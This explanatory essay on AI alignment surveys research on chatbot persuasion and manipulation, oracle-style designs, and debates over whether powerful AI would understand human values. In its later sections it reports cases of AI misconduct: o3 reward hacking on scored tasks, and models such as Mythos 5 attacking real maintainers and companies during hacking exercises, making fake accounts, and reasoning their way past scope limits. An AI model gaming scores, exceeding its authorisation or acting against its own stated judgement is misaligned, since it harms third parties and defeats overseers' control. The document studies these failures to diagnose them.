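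The most persuasive models usually made the most factual claims, and those claims were less often true. Instructing GPT-4o to rely on information lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Telling one model to make things up also lowered its accuracy but did not make it more persuasive, so inaccuracy itself did not seem to increase persuasion.

Other studies have mostly confirmed that chatbots can change minds, but their findings differ on how. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which neither tailored messages nor long conversations did better than one basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues'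 results agree on tailoring, but they found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. A chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees reserved for state residents by 20 percentage points, and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved 13.6% of people and an advertisement moved about 6%, though the advertisement figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study. Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from longer exposure, since the advertisements lasted at most a minute and a typical conversation ran to seven turns.

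Chen and colleagues found that instructions to use information made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 almost in half, from 20 points to 11. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged a concrete action, such as signing a petition. The chatbots' use of this method was not random, so it may not have caused the larger changes.

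All these experiments measure how well a model persuades when someone tells it to, not whether it would do so for its own ends. Shifting somebody's view on the minimum wage is also easier than talking an engineer into handing over a password. Participants were paid to take part, and people without that reason to stay might close the window.

### When manipulation counts as dangerous

Persuasion is an ordinary part of life, so developers and regulators have to decide which kinds to worry about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. By that standard, even a failed attempt does some harm. The European Union's AI Act is narrower. It forbids subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are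 likely to cause, significant harm.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's danger level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. Neither framework has a numerical limit on how much a model can change people's opinions.

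Severe harm is hard to test for because researchers cannot ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for smaller effects in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, money or health with Gemini 3 Pro, then chose whether to act on their conclusions; one task involved real money. The researchers told some versions of the model to manipulate participants. They gave other versions a hidden goal but told them not to deceive. A control group read information cards.

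The model could manipulate people when told to, and it changed both their beliefs and their behaviour. The results differed between topics and between countries, so a model that seems safe in a British conversation about pensions may not be safe in an Indian one about medicine. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how often it succeeded, so a developer who counted only the tactics could miss a model that used few of them but often succeeded.

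### Understanding without the power to act

Developers could also impose the opposite restriction, letting a system understand people but giving it no power to act. The simplest example is an oracle, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes as an AI intended only to answer questions.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more detailed design, Scientist AI, in 2025. One part generates theories that might explain the data. Another part uses those theories to answer questions and gives probabilities to express the uncertainty in its answers. Neither part is meant to have goals of its own or to make plans. Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

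Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to help with research and to guard against more dangerous AI. Before the water controller shut a valve, for example, Scientist AI could estimate the chance that this would seriously harm someone, and a simple rule could block the action if the chance was too high. The controller itself would not have to understand or care about the residents.

The arrangement depends on how reliably the guard rejects harmful plans when the controller searches through many of them. Suppose the guard mistakenly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. If the controller generates ten thousand harmful plans that would each cut leakage, about ten will get through, and the controller will pick the one that cuts leakage most. The guard's estimate is a proxy, and Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that optimising hard against a proxy can worsen the outcome it is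 meant to measure.

An oracle's answers can also have effects. If developers trained it to give answers that people like, it might learn to persuade them, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues want to train their system to explain the data rather than to please people. A user could also repeatedly ask the oracle for the best next step towards a goal and have a program carry out each answer. The oracle and the program would together form an agent, even if the oracle had no goals. Preventing this requires controlling who uses the oracle and what they connect it to.

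Critics of such restrictions also doubt that people would settle for a system that only gives advice. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems able to act would outcompete passive ones because they save their owners work and learn faster by choosing which information to gather. The strength of this objection depends on the job. A government deciding whether to build a reservoir has time for people to read the advice and make the choice, but people can't do that for thousands of valves that need adjusting every minute.

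## Whether a system able to defeat humans would also understand them

In the incapable case, a system has enough skill to defeat people but too little to predict what they would object to. Some critics think no such system could exist, because any system clever enough to seize a region's water supply would also know that the residents want water. If they are right, ignorance is a problem only in weak systems, and powerful ones are dangerous only because of their motivation.

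### Brilliant machines that make elementary blunders

The psychologist Steven Pinker states the objection most bluntly in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He considers several stories like that of an AI that floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls these stories "self-refuting" because they require an AI intelligent enough to rewire human brains but unable to understand a simple request. In his view, working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, not an extra feature that engineers might forget to add.

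In a related argument, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the usual picture of a superintelligent machine that beats people at every cognitive task but lacks common sense (*What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Quanta Magazine, 2022). She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports this picture. In her view, human intelligence is deeply connected with people's goals, values and culture, and she expects a generally intelligent machine to develop its goals through something like an upbringing.

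The fact that these abilities occur together in humans doesn't show that they must in machines. Pinker's own account of intelligence gives a reason to doubt it. He describes intelligence as a collection of "gadgets", each with knowledge about a particular kind of problem, and compares the AI systems of his day to idiot savants. A machine made of gadgets could have an excellent one for breaking into computers and a poor one for understanding its owner. His objection therefore holds only if the gadgets needed to defeat people include those needed to understand them.

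Richard Loosemore, whose criticism Bensinger was answering in 2013, tried to show that the blunder would involve a contradiction. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) returns to the AI that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Its engineers protest that they never meant this and that its reasoning must have gone wrong. The AI treats the drip plan as beyond question, even though it knows its reasoning can go wrong because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut some searches short.

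Loosemore calls this attitude the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and argues that no coherent system could combine it with knowledge of its own fallibility. He expects the nanny to notice the conflict and redesign itself to weigh many weak clues at once, as human brains do, so that a single bad inference could not override the rest. In a version he posted online, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that the redesigned system would "(probably)" be safer.

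Loosemore's argument works well against a system that is trying to do what its engineers mean, because their protest is strong evidence that it has made a mistake. If it ignored evidence that plain, it would probably ignore evidence about other things too, and would be easier to defeat. But as Bensinger replied, a system can know what its makers meant and not care. If its goal is only to get dopamine into people, it has no false belief to correct and can continue without contradicting itself. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write in *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?* that their titanium-cube maker has "no flaw in its predictive understanding of the world". The critics and MIRI therefore agree more than they seem to about what a superintelligent system would know.

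An older exchange, which Loosemore recounts, shows how a system could have the knowledge to avoid a blunder and still make it. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people, then fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that a system able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face. It probably could, but the network that scores its plans might be unable to, and the rest of the system would pursue the plans that network scored highly. Similarly, the language models in Gao and colleagues' experiments learned about people from text but pursued high scores from a separate reward model.

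### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case that AI threatens humanity's existence uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

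They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Humans would lose control only to an AI with general intelligence, which covers the full range of human abilities, including reflection on one's own goals. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

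Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary descendant of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who fear such a system expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, and that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. A real Go program is harmless because it considers nothing except the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game, such as money, electricity and people, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why it wouldn't also think about its goal.

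The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which separates being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "wins more games" to AlphaGo+++, a hypothetical Go-playing system, it can consider whether keeping promises is better, other things being equal, and correctly conclude that it is not.

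Häggström thinks the system could reflect on its goal as well as anyone but would rarely change it. A paperclip maximiser might adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, for example, if a stronger AI promised it a mountain of paperclips in return. He counts all this reasoning as instrumental and thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He leaves open whether objective moral truths exist that could undermine the argument.

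Häggström's reply defends the unmotivated case well, but it does not help the incapable case. A program that thinks of bribing its opponent has to know that people want money, and one that foresees being turned off has to know that someone might want to do that. Each step outside the game seems to require more knowledge about people. Müller and Cannon mention this difficulty, though they grant for the sake of argument that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible.

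Still, the knowledge a system needs to defeat humans is mostly about what they will do. AlphaGo+++ could predict that its opponent would take a bribe without predicting that he would be ashamed of it for the rest of his life.

### Whether spotting a deception is easier than inventing one

Christiano gives a more precise reason to expect power and understanding to grow together. In *Corrigibility*, he imagines a system that evaluates each action by predicting how its overseer would answer "how happy would you be if I did this?" If the system were considering an action because it would manipulate her, Christiano thinks it would not be hard to predict that she would object. He argues that judging whether a plan misleads someone, given a description of it, is easy compared with devising a plan that does.

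Suppose an AI system that controls a water supply is trying to convince the chief engineer that every district has water when one is dry. To write such a report, it has to predict what she would believe after reading each of many drafts and compare that belief with the truth. Judging whether a single draft is deceptive takes only one such prediction and comparison, so a system that can find a deceptive report can already recognise one.

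If Christiano is right, a system becomes less likely to mispredict its overseer as it becomes smarter. He also expects plenty of evidence about this in advance, because if near-future systems can predict objections well enough, their superintelligent successors should be able to as well.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks this view of "easiness" reflects a human standpoint. People have a lifetime of practice at noticing when someone is being fooled. Any report on a water network leaves out almost everything, including trivial details like the colour of the valves, but it might also leave out that a district has no water. An engineer sees at once which omission matters, but a system that doesn't know what she cares about might not.

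Christiano answers that he is comparing two tasks for the same system, so the comparison doesn't depend on what people find easy. This seems right for deliberate deception, because a system cannot plan to create a false belief without representing that belief. Yudkowsky's doubt is stronger when no deception is involved. The tree planter was not looking for ways to upset people when it chose their farmland. Its search did not require it to predict their reaction, so a better search would not have given it that ability.

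Christiano again limits his argument mostly to situations like those in training. This limit is serious because a system that has just gained the power to defeat people is in a situation it cannot have met before. He thinks the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, in which developers look for cases where the system fails and train it on them.

### Game-playing programs and language models

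Great skill doesn't always come with an understanding of people. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without learning anything about human values. Müller and Cannon point out that a chess program contains no information even about what the pieces look like. But such programs have no power outside their games.

Language models, by contrast, learn about people from text before developers train them to act. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that moral concepts appear without explicit moral training. Researchers can tell from a model's internal activity which broad moral concerns, such as harm or fairness, a text involves. The signal is clearest in the middle layers.

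The leading general-purpose systems are language models or contain them, so the most likely path to a very powerful system includes learning a great deal about people. But a company could instead train a controller for factories or power stations entirely in simulation, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, and then connect it to real machinery. Its owners would give it power by connecting it, even if it understood no one.

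### Predicting everyday judgements

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict what people consider appropriate. The researchers combined 37 actions with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. There were also 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

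GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any single participant's ratings were. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers to match the human ratings, it still beat 553 of the 555 participants. In a second study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, OpenAI's GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

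The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of what society accepts. That is reasonable, but a participant who disagrees with most people still counts as inaccurate, even if she knows what they think.

GPT-4.5 predicted that people would rate reading in church as fairly inappropriate, at 2.7, but they rated it 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of prayer books. The models' errors were correlated, so a developer who used one model to check another's predictions could miss the mistakes they share.

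### Predictions across cultures

A test in one country cannot show how well a model understands people elsewhere. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 language models with two international surveys. The World Values Survey asks people how justifiable they find such things as abortion or cheating on taxes, and the study used answers on 19 topics from 55 countries. A Pew Research Center survey supplied answers to eight moral questions from 39 countries. For each country and topic, a model had to recall the local norms, reason about them and give a score from −1 to 1. The researchers averaged five attempts and calculated the correlation with the survey results, where 1 would be a perfect match.

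| Model | Correlation with the World Values Survey | Correlation with the Pew survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| o1-mini | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The best results improve greatly on earlier research, in which GPT-3 reached correlations of only 0.35 to 0.41 on the World Values Survey. But the average correlation across the models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world. Roughly speaking, predictions with a correlation of 0.82 account for two-thirds of the variation in people's answers, and those with a correlation of 0.61 account for little more than a third. The models did worst on sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

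A high score does not require much cultural knowledge. People nearly everywhere condemn theft more strongly than divorce, so a model could do fairly well by giving every country the same answers. The surveys also reduce each country to an average, so a model that matches the average for India could still badly misjudge a particular village or religious minority there.

### Unfamiliar dilemmas and the reasons behind an answer

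In the Moral Machine experiment, people from around the world decided whom a driverless car should spare in hypothetical brake failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that larger models' choices agree closely with people's overall preferences but are much more extreme. If 60% of people would spare one group, for example, a model might spare it almost every time. Its choices would match the majority's but would not show that 40% disagree. Researchers asked the models to make the choices themselves, not to predict people's choices, so some models might have predicted the split correctly if asked. The models' judgements also changed with the language of the question.

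*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent, and says that models often struggle with concrete situations where values conflict. This matters for the incapable case because a powerful system would constantly face such conflicts. It is easy to predict that people want water to be both cheap and clean, but harder to predict how much of one they would give up for the other.

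*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model might oppose shutting off a clinic's water because patients need it, or because its training text contained many similar stories with the same ending. Either model would pass an ordinary test, but only the first is likely to take into account a patient using a dialysis machine at home.

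Haas and colleagues want tests designed to make a model fail as well as tests that look for evidence of competence. They also want evaluators to account for moral disagreement between cultures, since companies release the same model all over the world. Their paper describes how to measure competence but does not report whether models have it.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), reviewed existing evaluations and found that they focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. They think researchers pay too much attention to the verdict and too little to the reasoning. Carefully chosen scenarios have another weakness as tests of a powerful system, because whoever writes them has already picked out the facts that matter. The water controller would have to find the clinic for itself among thousands of valves and pressure readings.

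### Technical skill and understanding do not always rise together

OpenAI optimised o1-mini for step-by-step reasoning, yet it came last of the 20 models on the World Values Survey, behind a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that tests of reasoning and tests of cultural knowledge may measure different abilities. But o1-mini did well on the Pew survey, and its World Values Survey result does not show that training in reasoning caused the weakness. The model is also small, as its name suggests, and may have known less about the world.

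The contrast is larger in mathematics and cybersecurity. AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations and break into computer networks without human help, while their knowledge of people's moral attitudes still appears to depend on where those people live and how the question is worded. This is probably partly because technical work is easier to check. A computer can verify a proof, and an attempted break-in either succeeds or fails, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from every result. To check a model's prediction of what a Malawian farmer would object to, someone has to ask her, and she may later change her mind.

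This is one reason technical power could grow faster than understanding, even in systems that start with a broad knowledge of people. Their understanding isn't necessarily poor. The models of 2025 already predicted everyday American norms better than most people did, at least by Strimling and colleagues' measure. But they are weak in particular areas, and the average score doesn't show which ones.

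### Which kinds of ignorance remain plausible

A system that starts with little power and has to win the rest from people who resist is very unlikely to be totally ignorant of human preferences. To persuade or deceive those people, it would have to predict many of their objections. A specialised system could still be totally ignorant if it learned in simulation and its owners gave it power, or if it could win through hacking or machinery alone.

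Cultural ignorance is more plausible, though a powerful system could often fix it by reading more or asking. Whether it would do so depends on how much the knowledge would help it reach its goal. A system whose only goal is to cut leakage has a strong reason to learn about the engineer who can reopen the valves and almost none to learn about the patients at the clinic. It could therefore have an excellent model of the people who can interfere with its plans and a poor model of everyone else.

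Ignorance is hardest to rule out in situations that nobody has been in. Suppose the water controller designs a harmless bacterium that halves how much water people need to drink. Some residents might be delighted and others revolted, and nothing anyone has written would settle how many. The residents themselves might not know how they felt until they heard about it. A more powerful system can create more such situations. If it also searches through thousands of plans for one it expects people to accept, it will tend to pick a plan that people would object to more than it predicts. Greater intelligence would reduce these errors, but it would also take the system further from cases where anyone had checked its predictions.

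Philosophical ignorance could last longer than every other kind, because even if a system could perfectly predict what people believe about whether a simulated mind can suffer, those people could be wrong.

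## How to tell inability from lack of motivation

Suppose the water controller has shut a district's valves and a dialysis patient has died. The logs record what the controller did but not why, so the engineers can't tell whether they need to improve its model of people or its motivation.

### Four tests for a harmful act

The engineers can load a copy of the controller as it was just before the closure, connect it to a simulated network and try four things.

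The simplest test is to describe the valve closure to a separate copy of the system that isn't working on leakage, and ask whether anybody would object. If the copy says no, the system probably can't predict the objection. If it says yes, the system has the ability but may not have used it when it shut the valves. The wording of the question matters, because asking "Would anyone mind?" already hints that somebody would.

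The engineers can also give the controller a fact it may have lacked, such as the clinic's address, and let it continue. If it now leaves the valves open, it probably shut them before because it didn't know that fact. If it shuts them again, either the fact made no difference or the controller didn't believe it. The engineers should add one thing at a time, because a system may disregard the fact that a clinic exists and still obey a notice that it has no permission to touch the valves.

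Prompting the controller to consider the people affected gives it no new information. Before it acts, the engineers might have it list everyone who will lose water. If that alone keeps the valves open, the controller could already predict that people would object but wasn't using that prediction. But the request also suggests what the engineers want, and the controller may just be responding to that.

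Finally, they should repeat every trial many times from the same starting point. A controller that shuts the valves in every run has some stable reason for doing so, which could be a gap in its model of people or a goal that outweighs them. If it shuts the valves only in some runs, its failure is erratic. A short series of good runs proves little, because a controller that shuts the valves in 5% of runs has a 28% chance of getting through 25 runs without shutting them.

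| What the engineers see | Most likely explanation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts no objection, even with all the facts | It cannot model that preference | It is hiding what it can predict |
| A missing fact changes its prediction and its choice | It did not know the fact | It took the fact as an order, or as a sign of a test |
| A prompt to consider people changes its choice | It does not normally consult its predictions | It is following a hint |
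| It predicts the objection and shuts the valves anyway | It gives the objection too little weight, or none | It thinks the situation is unreal, or that it has permission |
| It chooses differently in identical runs | Its regard for people is unreliable | It is close to indifferent between two plans |

To tell whether the controller gives objections too little weight or none, the engineers can make closing the valves less rewarding. A controller that gives objections some weight should leave the valves open once the reward is small enough.

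### Models that cheat and admit it

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, found a fairly clear case of a model lacking motivation rather than ability. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming and research tasks that software scored automatically. In one task, it was asked to write a fast program, but it found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned that. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the job. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when testers asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

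METR contrasts o3 with an older agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to play, so it could not have known that it was cheating.

Telling o3 what users wanted made little difference. On another task, METR ran it 20 times with each of several prompts. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), it cheated in 16 runs with the original prompt and in 19 when the prompt told it to use only methods the designer probably intended. That difference could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly did not stop the cheating. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 runs, though METR expected the model to recognize that the story was contrived.

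Some of o3's cheating may still have been a misunderstanding. On certain tasks it reliably answered that its actions matched the user's intentions. METR also considers whether models treat its tasks as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge. Human testers apparently did not see the tasks that way, since METR knows of only one who cheated like this, even though they were paid more for higher scores.

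Cheating rates also varied widely. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one collection of tasks, and in every run on one task from another collection, where it could read the scoring code. A diagnosis of inability or lack of motivation therefore applies to a particular act, since the same model can misunderstand what its user wants on one task and understand but ignore it on the next.

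### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left the model's internet access on and its usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Nobody was harmed, but in the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code.

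Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the attack was largely a factual mistake. In August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the model understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

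In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the model's behaviour by supplying the missing facts. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated replies from the internet so that nothing the model did could reach anyone. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification. In separate trials, they asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

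After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would do harm and fall outside the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting those in which it only made preparations. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, the number fell to three. The model usually followed an instruction not to attack, but the facts that would justify that instruction had no visible effect on its actions.

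Mythos 5 might have continued because it did not believe the facts. The researchers therefore studied the arguments models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 types they judged clearly invalid. A common one was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 also argued that the clock's date, in 2026, was an invented future date, although the model came into use in June 2026.

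All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A system that was merely bad at weighing evidence should have made some mistakes in the other direction. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer of these mistakes than Mythos 5, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably served the model's drive to finish its task, though they had little information about the model's training. Such reasoning is a problem for diagnosing a system by giving it facts, because that test assumes the system will weigh them fairly.

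The other models in the comparison behaved similarly but less consistently. Six of the seven often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

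The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how many attacks resembled those of the controller who never asks. Depending on the model, the reasoning explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack. In the rest, the model may not have considered such harm, or may have considered it without writing it down.

To see whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios with the same temptation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six models in 8% or fewer. A low rate was not always a sign of good motives. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not completing an attack. Claude Opus 5, which attempted a delivery in 1% of runs, mostly cited harm or the limits of its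 task. A test that counted only attempted deliveries would rate GPT-5.5 slightly safer than Opus 5, though GPT-5.5 might well attack more often without the obstacles.

### Explaining the evidence away

In four cases, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet, which they had been told they could not reach. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdrew that explanation in September and conceded that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

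The most serious of these incidents again involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence without the surrounding task, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet in its reasoning. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not considered whether the other 27% were real. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but it rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

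Anthropic then replayed the incidents with different facts inserted. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, reacted quite differently from Mythos 5.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Replays in which it acted against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
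| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet the model went ahead as often as before. A flat statement that the target was real deterred the model from attacking it, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This suggests that the model had some inhibition against attacking real systems but could get around it as long as the evidence left any room for doubt.

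Anthropic describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness. Even a well-meaning system can reason its way to a false belief about its surroundings. But Mythos 5 was also reckless, because it took a risk that its own stated beliefs did not justify. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. A careful agent would stop and check before taking a 5% chance of robbing a stranger. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% and carried on.

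Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. When asked, it said the target was a real company 89% of the time, and that it was authorised to get in 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given that authorisation, it conceded in every case that nobody had. In the replays, it raised the question in its own reasoning only 1.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 is about as close as a real system has come to the unasking controller, because it could work out that the company had not agreed, and changed course when something drew its attention to that, but almost never thought to check.

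Assessors can't easily avoid these distinctions. METR (2026) rates incidents partly by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended limits. Opus 4.7 knew that it was in a real company's system, and would have known that it had no right to be there if it had considered the question.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The company released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, more training on impossible tasks reduced the average severity of biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. Teaching a model when to give up adds little to what it knows about strangers' wishes, so the improvement also suggests a lack of motivation rather than inability, although the comparison covers only 12 scenarios.

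### Steady and erratic failures

A single run can make a system look better than it is. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model broke into a third party's system, then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped, apparently acting on what it had just learned. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If whatever kept it going through one set of ten actions also kept it going through the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

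Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the same model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then abandoned the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had gone offline. It had apparently attacked strangers more because it had no approved way to stop than because it wanted to attack them.

Mythos 5 was inconsistent in a more predictable way. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. With one turn of its own work in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three turns, 40%. The model must have understood the reminder, because it usually obeyed when it had just seen it, but after further turns the momentum of its own work seems to have overridden the reminder.

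*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure how erratic a system is. When a system answers the same question many times, its average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. If the right water pressure for a district is 50, a controller that sets 40 every time has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. One that sets 40 half the time and 60 the other half has the same error, all from variance. The study calls the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". It found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in some experiments and less so in others.

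If this pattern holds, the failures of powerful systems on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The cause could still be either inability or lack of motivation. The controller that always sets 40 might be wrong about what the residents want, or it might be saving water at their expense. The one that alternates might be guessing, or it might take the residents into account only on some days. An accident at a water plant can also kill people even if it wouldn't happen again on a second run.

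Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 trials, but every trial began in the middle of an attack, with a summary that laid out the next steps. The results show that the model reliably continued a plan of this kind, and are weaker evidence of how often it would start one.

### Why a stated judgement may not be the one in use

Language models often do things they have called wrong, without the hesitation people tend to expect. Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then argued itself into it during a simulated business task. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers but carried on anyway in 210 of those, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

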